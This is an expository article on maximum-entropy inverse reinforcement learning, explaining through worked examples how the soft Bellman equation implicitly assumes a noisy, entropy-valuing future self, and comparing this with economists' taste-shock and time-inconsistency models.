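# Soft-optimal future selves in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

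## Why must a method that infers rewards assume something about the demonstrator's later choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes with numbers, and searches for behaviour that collects a high total. The inverse problem starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

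Inferring rewards from demonstrations is useful because rewards are hard to write down. Most adults can show a machine how to drive, but few could give it a formula for driving well. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) name driving as a natural use for the method. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

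To infer rewards from behaviour that spans several steps, a method needs both the record of choices and an assumption about how the person, at each step, expected to choose later. The popular maximum-entropy methods make the rather peculiar assumption that the later self chooses noisily but in line with present preferences, and that this self's freedom to choose is valuable in its own right.

### States, actions and the value of an action

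The standard description of a sequence of choices is a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator, the person or agent under observation, is in some state s and picks an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′, and this probability depends only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a constant proportion for every step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

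The value of an action has a part that arrives now and a part that arrives later:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and V(s′), the continuation value, is what the demonstrator expects to get from the next state onward, given the choices it expects to make.

An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The algorithm applies this rule in reverse to find which reward functions would have produced the observed policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that this is a lot to expect of a simple rule, since a full account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

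### A road that leads to a junction

Suppose a driver is leaving home for the office and can take the motorway or a back road. The motorway goes straight there, and the driver values that trip at 1.5. The back road leads to a junction, where the driver can turn left and arrive early or turn right, pass a bakery and arrive late. While still at home, the driver values the left turn at 2 and the right turn at 0. The back road itself has a value of 0, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting, so γ is 1.

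Even when the roads and rewards stay the same, the value of the back road depends on what the driver expects to do at the junction. A driver who expects to turn left should value the back road at 2 and take it. A driver who expects to toss a coin should value it at 1 and take the motorway. If the driver expects to turn right, the back road is worth 0.

An observer who knows how the driver values the two turns can try to infer the motorway's value from seeing the driver take it. If the observer assumes a hard-optimal future self, one who will choose the best action without error, the motorway must be worth at least 2. If the observer assumes the driver would choose between the turns by coin toss, it must be worth at least 1. The true value is 1.5, which the first assumption rules out and the second allows. An observer who assumes nothing about the choice at the junction learns only that the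 motorway is worth at least 0.

An observer who puts the driver's actual turns at the junction into the calculation is assuming that the driver foresaw them correctly, because the value of the back road depends on the turn the driver expected while still at home. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) defines an action's expected utility in terms of the choice rule the agent believes it will follow later. The demonstrator's forecast is irrelevant only when later choices make no difference to value, or when γ is 0 and the demonstrator gives the future no weight.

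### Why the models contain noise

So far the driver has acted perfectly on each forecast. Now suppose the observer has a record of 100 mornings at the junction, with 99 left turns and one right turn. A model of perfect choice gives this record probability zero under every reward function that ranks either turn above the other. The observer must therefore conclude that the driver values the two turns exactly equally, despite the 99 left turns.

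Rawat and Rust use the term "statistical degeneracy" for the general problem that people in the same observed state make different choices, which a model of perfect choice cannot explain. The usual solution is to allow for mistakes by the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer point out that adding noise accounts for suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. This matters because people often fail to choose the best action in complicated tasks.

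The commonest form of noise is the softmax rule:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum is over all actions a′ available in s. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choice probabilities depend on value. (Some papers, including those of Skalse and Abate, call it the temperature.) At the junction the two turns differ in value by 2, so the driver turns left on 50% of mornings with β = 0, 73% with β = 0.5, 88% with β = 1 and 98% with β = 2. As β grows without limit, this share approaches 100%. The record of 99 to 1 fits a β of about 2.3.

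Only the product of β and the difference in value affects the choice. A driver who turns left on 88% of mornings might have a difference of 2 and a β of 1, or a difference of 1 and a β of 2, so an observer has to fix the scale some other way.

Softmax specifies how noise enters the present choice, but not what the demonstrator expects later, which is already included in Q. The Boltzmann-rational model, one of the most common, uses optimal action values for Q. With β = 1, the driver in this model values the back road at 2, as if certain to turn correctly at the junction, but then turns the wrong way on 12% of mornings. A driver who expected those errors and averaged over them would value the back road at 1.76. The maximum causal entropy model, the other common noisy model, uses the soft Bellman equation, which gives a value higher than both.

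### When the later self wants something else

All of these later selves, careful or clumsy, share the present self's preferences. Whether real people's later selves share them too depends largely on how those people discount future rewards.

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. In a choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, the larger sum is always one day further off, so the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ. Someone with a daily γ above about 0.91 prefers the $110 whether they choose on day 0 or day 30.

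Hyperbolic discounting multiplies by 1/(1 + kt) instead, where k sets the steepness. Evans and colleagues use the same pair of sums with k equal to 1 per day, which is very steep but makes the arithmetic easy. On day 0 the $100 counts for 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 for 110/32, or 3.44, so the person plans to wait. On day 30 the $100 is available immediately and counts for the full 100, while the $110 is still a day away and counts for only 55, so the person abandons the plan and prefers the $100. The turning point is day 21, when each sum counts for exactly 10.

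This is time inconsistency, a predictable change in how someone ranks the same future options as those options come nearer. Someone who takes the $100 because an unexpected bill has arrived is not time-inconsistent in this sense, because their circumstances have changed. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) imagined a person who reconsiders a spending plan at later dates, with all their expectations about future desires and means borne out. He showed that the person will generally abandon the plan anyway. The exception, which he called the harmony case, is exponential discounting, where the discount rate is constant. Any other way of weighting rewards by their distance in time can produce reversals, a result that *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate,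 2024) extends to decision processes.

In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) give a more everyday example, a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that on February 1 virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when April 1 comes most of us would put the work off.

That is an appeal to experience, and the laboratory evidence is harder to interpret than it may look. People's valuations of delayed money follow a roughly hyperbolic pattern. But in *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found that this pattern is associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own valuations. It also grows when the task becomes more complex, and appears almost unchanged in similar calculations that involve no delay. Some of what looks like a change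 of preference is probably a mistake in valuing delayed payoffs, so we can't simply infer the shape of a person's preferences from the shape of their measured discounting.

Economists usually model a time-inconsistent person as a series of separate selves, each controlling only the present choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that the modeller must then say what the person believes about the preferences of future selves. They credit Strotz and Robert Pollak with setting out the two extreme answers.

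A naive agent believes that its future selves will want what it wants now. On day 0 it expects to wait for the $110, but on day 30 it takes the $100. It would see no reason on day 0 to pay for a contract that locked in the larger sum.

A sophisticated agent foresees the change exactly. On day 0, the sophisticated person knows they will end up choosing the $100, and would pay up to about 21 cents for the contract, the difference between 3.44 and 3.23. Strotz called this strategy precommitment. Without such a contract, they can still choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. O'Donoghue and Rabin see signs of sophistication in people who join savings clubs or check into alcohol clinics, and of naivety in people who keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

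### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

How much a wrong forecast matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. If the aim is imitation, a wrong forecast and a wrong reward can cancel out. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

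The other aim is to learn what the person wants, and for this aim the errors do not cancel. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke each day and still be wrong about what they value.

An observer can predict the driver's choices correctly and still infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the driver wants to be early when leaving home but knows that the smell of bread at the junction would lead to a stop at the bakery, and so takes the motorway every day. An observer who assumes a hard-optimal future self concludes that the motorway is worth at least 2, and correctly predicts that the driver will take it tomorrow. Then roadworks close the right turn to the bakery. The driver switches to the back road, which is now safely worth 2 against the motorway's 1.5, but the observer's model still predicts the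 motorway. Economists estimate preferences largely to predict the effects of changes like this one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under a high tax on new cars, and used them to predict what would happen under tax rates with little precedent in the data.

An observer could attribute the driver's morning habits to noise, since the standard models already include a noise term and most of them are used for people whose preferences nobody has checked for consistency. This leaves open what kind of later self the models assume and why its freedom to choose should count as value. It also leaves open whether a term for random error can represent a later self who predictably wants something else.

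## What later self does the maximum-entropy model assume?

The maximum-entropy model's later self is a by-product of a statistical argument about which pattern of behaviour an observer should assume when many patterns fit the same records.

The model represents the recorded trips as feature counts. A feature is a measurable property of a step, such as a mile of motorway or a hard left turn, and its count is the total over a trip. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's result on imitation relies on this. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the demonstrator's behaviour is imperfect, only mixtures of policies can match its counts, and many different mixtures do.

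They chose among the candidates with the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The observer takes the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. Entropy measures this uncertainty and equals −Σ p log p for a choice with probabilities p. With natural logarithms, a certain choice has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has 0.69.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adapted the principle to situations where information arrives bit by bit. A driver picks a road before learning what the traffic on it is like, so the traffic cannot influence the pick. Causal entropy therefore adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the demonstrator has seen so far. In the discounted form that Gleave and Toyer use, it is

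H = E[ −Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where π is the policy. Among all policies whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's average counts, the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss. If an adversary could pick the true behaviour from everything consistent with the counts, no other prediction would limit the damage better.

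Nothing so far mentions what the demonstrator expects of itself. That appears once we solve the maximisation.

### Deriving the model for two choices

The driver's trip reduces to a problem with two choices. The demonstrator first chooses between Stop, which ends the trip, and Go, which has no reward of its own and leads to a choice between A and B. Let p be the probability of Go, and q the probability of A after Go. The features are the three endings, with expected counts of 1 − p for Stop, pq for A and p(1 − q) for B.

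With h for the entropy of a two-way choice, and no discounting, the causal entropy is

H = h(p) + p·h(q)

The factor p is there because the choice between A and B happens only after Go.

The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to attach a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Here each of the three counts gets a weight θ, and the quantity to maximise becomes

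h(p) + p·h(q) + θ_Stop(1 − p) + θ_A·pq + θ_B·p(1 − q)

plus terms that do not depend on p or q. This is entropy plus expected reward, with the multipliers in the place where rewards would go. It is the only sense in which the method finds a reward, and Gleave and Toyer say that the similarity to ordinary planning equations leaves us "(somewhat) justified" in reading the multipliers this way.

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference, which gives

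q = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

This is the softmax rule with β = 1. A small change in p makes no difference either, which gives

log( p / (1 − p) ) = [ qθ_A + (1 − q)θ_B + h(q) ] − θ_Stop

This is again a softmax, now between Stop and Go. The bracket is the value of Go, and it contains the expected reward of the later choice plus that choice's entropy. The entropy term appears because the choice between A and B can only be reached through Go, so a higher p adds more of that choice's entropy to the total. The preference for variety follows from maximising total entropy over a sequence in which early actions decide which later choices occur, and is not a separate assumption.

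(In so small an example the three counts already determine p and q. Maximising entropy then settles only which rewards explain them. In larger problems, with fewer features than paths, it also selects the policy.)

The same steps work for any Markov decision process. In the general solution that Ziebart and colleagues derive, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its own reward plus, for every later step, the expected reward minus the expected log probability of the later action. If Q(s, a) stands for that whole exponent, the probabilities in a state add up to 1 only if we divide by the sum of the exponentials. The logarithm of this sum is the value of the state:

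V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ V(s′) ]

This is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning, uses the maximum of Q instead of the log-sum-exp. Ziebart (2010) develops the method at length in his thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and describes such equations as relaxations of Bellman's.

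Giving the entropy a weight of 1/β puts the inverse temperature back in:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Behaviour does not determine β and the reward scale separately, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

### Fitting the reward weights

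To find the weights, the algorithm starts with an initial set, solves the soft Bellman equation for the policy they imply, and computes the feature counts expected under that policy. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to the observed count minus the expected count, and repeats.

Suppose 100 records show 35 endings at Stop, 57 at A and 8 at B. With every weight at 0, A and B are equally likely after Go, and Go has a soft value of log 2, or about 0.69, against 0 for Stop. The model therefore predicts Go two times in three, and each ending one time in three. The observed share minus the expected share is +0.02 for Stop, +0.24 for A and −0.25 for B, so the algorithm raises A's weight a good deal and lowers B's. It repeats this until the expected shares match the observed ones. If we fix B's weight at 0, the other weights settle at about 2 for A and 1.5 for Stop.

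Even at the first guess, when all rewards are zero, the model gives Go a higher probability than Stop because Go leads to another choice.

Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure is the same as maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the records most probable. Researchers who replace the weighted sum with a neural network still maximize the likelihood. They lose the maximum-entropy justification, but the method still seems to work well in practice. Because they also keep the soft Bellman equation, their models assume the same later self.

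### Soft value is expected reward plus entropy

In the two-choice example, the value of Go was an expected reward plus an entropy. The general equation has a log-sum-exp instead, and the two are equal. The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule and rearranging gives

V(s) = Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s)

for every action a. Averaging both sides over the actions, with the probabilities π, gives

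V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + (1/β) H(π)

The soft value of a state, V(s), is the average action value under π plus 1/β times the entropy of π. Any other set of action probabilities gives a sum that is lower than V(s) by 1/β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the same result from the first-order condition.

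Let A be worth 2 and B worth 0, like the two turns at the junction, with β = 1 and γ = 1. The later self again picks A with probability 0.88, for an expected reward of 1.76. Adding the entropy of 0.37 gives Go a soft value of 2.13, which is higher than 2, the largest reward Go can lead to. If Stop gives a reward of exactly 2, the model still predicts Go 53% of the time.

The excess depends on how noisy the later self is:

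| β | Share choosing A | Expected reward | Entropy ÷ β | Soft value of Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.46 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.76 | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.96 | 0.05 | 2.01 |

(The first row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) A noisier later self collects less reward, yet the present self puts a higher value on reaching the choice. As β falls towards 0, the soft value grows without limit, while the expected reward falls only to 1. Kang states that for β = 1 the log-sum-exp is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For general β, it exceeds the maximum by at most that logarithm divided by β.

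### A later self whose mistakes cost nothing

The identity above allows us to rewrite the recursion so that the later action appears in it explicitly:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ Q(s′, a′) − (1/β) log π(a′ | s′) ]

The average is now over both the next state s′ and the next action a′, which the later self draws from the softmax policy. Kang notes that this form of the equation is equivalent, but it makes the assumption about the later self much easier to see.

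Each later action contributes its value minus (1/β) times the log of its probability. The log of a probability is never positive, so subtracting it adds a bonus, which is larger for less likely actions. In the example, A is the likely choice, so it contributes 2 plus a bonus of only 0.13, while B contributes 0 plus a bonus of 2.13. Both total 2.13 because, as proved earlier, this quantity equals V(s) for every action.

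So the present self assigns Go the same value whichever option the later self picks. Picking B loses the later self 2 in reward but nothing in soft value.

The demonstrator expects its later self to want the same things, with the same weights. The later self also has the same β, so it will be as careful as the present self. The demonstrator knows the exact probability of each later action, and it counts the later self's unpredictability as a gain, worth 1/β units of reward per unit of entropy.

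Because of that last part, adding a worthless option can raise the soft value while lowering the expected reward. Suppose the later choice had a third option, C, also worth 0. The later self would now pick A only 79% of the time, and its expected reward would fall from 1.76 to 1.57, but the soft value of Go would rise from 2.13 to 2.24. Removing B from the original choice, leaving only A, would raise the expected reward to 2 but lower the soft value to 2. A demonstrator who actually valued options this way would give up as much as 0.13 in reward to keep B, an option it hopes not to use. By contrast, the sophisticated person choosing between the $100 and the $110 would pay to have the tempting option removed.

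### Does the soft-optimal agent stick to its plan?

An agent that wants its later choices to be uncertain may not sound like one that keeps to a plan, but the soft-optimal agent does. Its total score is

E[ Σ γ^t ( R_t + H_t/β ) ]

where H_t is the entropy of the choice at step t. Cut this sum at any later step k. The part before the cut is already in the past. The part after it is γ^k times the same kind of total, starting from whatever state the agent has reached. Multiplying by a positive constant never changes which policy comes out best. So if some other way of continuing scored higher from that state, switching to it would have raised the original total too, and the original plan would not have been the best one. The tail of an optimal policy is therefore optimal from every later state that the agent can reach.

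In the example, the demonstrator can ask before choosing Go which q it would like its later self to use. The best q is 0.88, which maximises 2q + h(q) at 2.13. Planning to choose A every time is worth only 2. When the later self reaches the choice, it maximises the same expression and so picks the same q. The demonstrator therefore correctly forecasts that it will pick B 12% of the time, and it has no wish to prevent this. Kang also proves that for γ below 1 the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, so no other forecast would be equally self-fulfilling.

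The result depends on discounting entropy at the same rate as reward, which Gleave and Toyer do partly for consistency with discounted returns. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent discounts later reward but not later entropy. From one step away, A would be worth 1 and the entropy would keep its full weight, so the agent would plan for its later self to pick A 73% of the time. On arrival, A would be worth 2 again, and the agent would pick it 88% of the time. It would break its own plan, as Strotz described for people who do not discount exponentially.

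The agreement between selves also holds only for the total that includes entropy. If only reward counted, the demonstrator should want its later self to choose A every time, since occasionally choosing B lowers its reward by 0.24 on average. A soft-optimal demonstrator does not regard this as a loss. The derivation does not establish whether a real person's entropy term represents errors or passing tastes that the observer cannot see.

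### Whole paths or one action at a time

The 2008 paper had reached the same model but started from a different problem. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn taxi drivers' route preferences from 12 weeks of GPS records of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They gave each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

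When the reward x for Stop is 1.5 in the Stop/Go problem, the paths to Stop, A and B have weights of exp(1.5), exp(2) and exp(0), so their probabilities are 35%, 57% and 8%. The soft Bellman equation gives the same probabilities in two steps. The agent chooses Go 65% of the time, and after Go it chooses A 88% of the time. Gleave and Toyer prove that the path model and the causal model agree whenever each action has only one possible outcome.

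The competing model at the time was the Boltzmann-rational model, which assigns probabilities one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues object to it using an example with three equally good routes between two places. One route separates at the start, and the other two share a stretch of road before they split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the trips, but the Boltzmann-rational model gives 50% to the route that separates early and 25% to each of the others. Its shares change on the return journey because the junctions come in a different order.

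A path competes only with the paths that branch off at the same junction, a problem called label bias in research on labelling sequences of text. This makes it harder to infer rewards because the best policy may not be the most probable one, and two policies with the same expected reward may have different probabilities.

The entropy bonus removes the bias. If Stop, A and B are all worth 2, the later self's choice between A and B adds a bonus of log 2, so the soft value of Go is 2 + log 2, or 2.69. Softmax between 2.69 and 2 then gives Go two thirds of the trips, in proportion to the number of routes through it.

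On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4%. The differences are statistically significant but small, and they show only that the path model predicted routes better, not that the drivers valued having more routes ahead of them.

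Giving equal probability to paths with equal reward also makes the model sensitive to how the modeller draws the map, because the number of paths depends partly on that choice. If a modeller records the two lanes of one road as two separate actions, the model adds up to 0.69 to the value of reaching that road (with β = 1), although the driver has gained no meaningful choice.

### When chance decides

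The path model and the causal model differ when actions have random outcomes. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of the random transitions along it, assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) call the original argument for this step heuristic.

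If a fair coin, rather than the later self, decides between A and B after Go, the average reward of Go is 1. The causal model also gives Go a value of 1, because its soft Bellman equation averages over next states and applies the log-sum-exp only to the demonstrator's actions.

In the path model, the path through A has a weight of ½exp(2) and the path through B has a weight of ½exp(0). Once the demonstrator has chosen Go, the model assigns A a probability of 88%, even though the coin is fair. This is the same probability as when a later self chose between A and B. The path model treats the coin flip as if it were a choice by another soft-optimal self with the demonstrator's preferences, and it assigns Go a value of 1.43.

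If the reward for Stop is 1.2, the causal model predicts Go 45% of the time and the path model 56%. The gap between the predictions is much wider when the prizes are further apart. With A at 4 and B at −2, the average prize is still 1 and the causal model still predicts 45%, but the path model predicts 89%.

Snoswell and colleagues found a cleaner derivation of the path model, which also helps to explain this behaviour. The model picks the distribution over paths that is closest to the environment's natural dynamics while matching the feature counts. This distribution can still differ from those dynamics, so it can change the odds of the coin, which no demonstrator can do. Gleave and Toyer describe the agent as seemingly able to choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a penalty equal to the logarithm of its improbability. In their example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, a safe route reaches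 a reward of 1 in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise leads to −100. If γ is small enough, the path model favours the shortcut.

As a result, an observer who uses the path model mistakes ordinary caution for a strong preference. Suppose a demonstrator follows the causal model and chooses Go 45% of the time when the coin decides between 2 and 0. The true value of Stop is 1.2, but the observer infers 1.63. Go is worth more under the path model, so only a higher value for Stop can explain why the demonstrator doesn't choose Go more often.

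Maximising the entropy of whole paths under the true odds does not solve the problem. As Gleave and Toyer show, path entropy is causal entropy plus the entropy of the random transitions, so the coin's entropy would add 0.69 to the value of Go. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call this transition entropy "bonus entropy" and note that removing it stops the learner from seeking out places just because they are unpredictable. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) points out that maximising causal entropy can take a convex form, which is much easier to solve reliably than the nonconvex problem of maximising path entropy.

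The causal model thus applies the bonus only to the demonstrator's own later choices, not to random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics, using five flawed attempts to hover that they made by adding noise to an optimal controller. The learned policy matched the performance of the flawed attempts, as the theory guarantees, and a controller optimal for the learned cost function did better. An older method, maximum margin planning, did badly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal.

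This is good evidence that the method handles noise, but it cannot test the assumption about the later self. With quadratic costs and linear dynamics, as in the helicopter example, the entropy of each later action is the same in every state. The entropy bonus then adds the same constant to every option, so it does not affect the choice. It does affect the choice in the Stop/Go problem, because only Go leads to a later choice.

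## Does the entropy term describe mistakes, changing tastes or the modeller's ignorance?

In the Stop/Go problem with β = 1, the later self picks B 12% of the time, although B is worth 2 less than A. The soft Bellman equation adds 0.37 to the value of Go for this variety in the later self's choices. Whether that bonus makes sense depends on why the later self would pick B.

The later self may choose B by mistake. Or B may sometimes be the better option for reasons the observer can't see, as when the driver at the junction is hungry and wants something from the bakery. The later self might also randomize on purpose. Or the 12% may reflect only the observer's ignorance and have nothing to do with the demonstrator's mind. Each explanation can produce the same softmax probabilities, but whether the 0.37 benefits anybody depends on which explanation is correct.

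### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists reached the soft Bellman equation about two decades before machine-learning researchers, starting from hidden tastes instead of entropy. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine and risk a breakdown on the road, or replace it with a rebuilt one for about $8,000. Rust took ten years of monthly records for 104 buses and inferred the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. In a footnote he called this the "inverse" problem, 13 years before Ng and Russell's paper.

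Across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines after about 216,000 miles on average, but he replaced some before 85,000 miles and others after 385,000. No optimal rule based on mileage alone would produce such a spread. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also responded to things missing from the records, perhaps an odd noise or a mechanic's hunch. In this model Zurcher always takes the best action, and his choices look random only to the economist. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) analyses the general class of models in which the agent knows her own utility but the analyst does not.

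Rawat and Rust set out the model in its modern form, called dynamic discrete choice. The reward for action a in state s is R(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a taste shock. The agent sees the present shocks before choosing but knows only the probabilities of future ones. Each step brings new shocks, independent of the old ones and of each other. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where

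Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ max over a′ of ( Q(s′, a′) + ε(a′) ) ]

If the entropy term describes changing tastes, the Bellman equation is an ordinary one with a maximum, so the later self is hard-optimal but has tastes that vary randomly. This variation is not time inconsistency, because the taste shocks are unpredictable and do not favour any option as it comes nearer.

### How a maximum becomes a log-sum-exp

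Economists usually give the shocks a Gumbel distribution to get a formula for the average maximum. A Gumbel shock with mean 0 and scale 1 is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x − c)), where c is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

The largest of several independent totals is below x only if every one of them is, so we multiply their probabilities:

P(max ≤ x) = Π exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)) − c)) = exp(−exp(−(x − L) − c))

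with L = log Σ exp Q(s, a). The result is the same Gumbel distribution moved along by L, so the average maximum is L, the log-sum-exp. A further integral shows that action a has the highest total with exactly the softmax probability. Shocks with a scale of 1/β put the inverse temperature back in.

In the example, the later self compares 2 plus a shock for A with 0 plus a separate shock for B. It chooses B 12% of the time, and the larger total averages 2.13. Each shock averages zero across all choices, but the chosen option's shock averages more than zero because the agent tends to choose an option when its shock is favourable. Kang proves that the chosen action's shock averages −log π(a | s), which is 0.13 when the agent picks A and 2.13 when it picks B. These are the same bonuses that the two actions received in the soft Bellman equation, and their average over many choices is the entropy,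 0.37. In Rust's model the entropy term is therefore ordinary reward that the agent receives but the observer cannot see.

Kang states the result as an equivalence theorem for two agents with the same reward function, discount factor and environment. One agent receives independent Gumbel shocks with mean 0 and scale 1, and the other receives an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Both have the same action values, the same policy and the same probability of producing any sequence of states and actions. If the shocks have mean m instead of 0, every action value rises by γm/(1 − γ) and the policy stays the same.

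So no record of states and actions, however long, can show whether an agent has shifting tastes or a liking for entropy. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that the inferred rewards are also identical under either interpretation, and they credit the equivalence to earlier work by Stefano Ermon and colleagues.

Rawat and Rust, whose survey brings the two fields together, accept the mathematics but doubt the machine-learning interpretation. They see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, as opposed to the rewards it brings. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014) suggest in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* that someone who is unsure of their own true utility, and who dislikes that kind of uncertainty, may mix their choices as a hedge. This could explain deliberate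 randomisation, but it seems an odd explanation for a driver occasionally taking the wrong turn.

### The same record can support opposite advice

Suppose a town council wants to know whether closing the right turn at the junction would hurt the driver, who turns left on 88% of mornings and right on 12%. The answer depends on why the driver turns right, which the record of turns doesn't show. If the right turns happen on hungry mornings, reaching the junction is worth 2.13 to the driver, and closing the turn lowers this to 2. If the right turns are mistakes, reaching the junction is worth only 1.76, and closing the turn raises this to 2.

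The soft Bellman equation gives the junction a value of 2.13 either way. If the right turns are mistakes, this amounts to assuming that the driver enjoys them, because expecting mistakes cannot raise the value above 2.

A coherent way to derive softmax choice from error is to assume that accuracy takes effort. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, describe an agent who can choose uniformly at random without effort but must exert effort to favour the better options. The effort is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choice probabilities and the uniform ones. With β = 1, this agent still picks A 88% of the time, with an effort of 0.33. The choice is worth 1.76 − 0.33 = 1.43, so the agent would much rather have A alone.

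Independent taste shocks do not model changing tastes very faithfully either. They attach to actions, including actions with no immediate effect, so choosing itself has a positive expected payoff. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with such shocks likes to decide as early as possible. Suppose the agent can choose between two equally good prizes now or at the next step, and will receive the prize at the next step either way. With γ = 0.9, choosing now adds 0.69 to the value of the prize, while waiting adds only 0.62. A person whose tastes changed from day to day would usually prefer to wait until they knew what they wanted.

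### What is an exact copy of an option worth?

Even the worthless option C raised the soft value of Go. With n options, the soft value exceeds the value of the best option by at most (log n)/β, and the difference is largest when all the options are equally good.

Adding an exact copy of A to the choice between A and B makes nothing new available, but it raises the soft value of Go from 2.13 to 2.76. If Stop is worth 1.5, the predicted share of Go rises from 65% to 78%. With ten identical versions of A, the soft value is 4.32 and the share is 94%.

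The extra 0.63 comes from treating the copy as a separate option with its own independent shock. Taste shocks don't justify this, because someone who wants A today wants an exact copy of it just as much, so both should have the same shock. The better total would then be the same with or without the copy, and the value would stay at 2.13.

The underlying assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is on offer. A is 7.4 times as likely as B before the copy is added, and each version of A is still 7.4 times as likely as B afterwards, so B's share must fall from 12% to 6%. In the classic example, commuters are evenly split between driving and taking a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, a softmax model predicts that the share of drivers will fall from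 a half to a third.

Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020) make the same complaint in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*. Their road network has two overlapping routes and a separate one, like the network in Ziebart and colleagues' argument about label bias. Softmax over whole routes gives each route a third of the traffic, which they call unrealistic. They find it more sensible to give half to the separate route and a quarter to each overlapping route.

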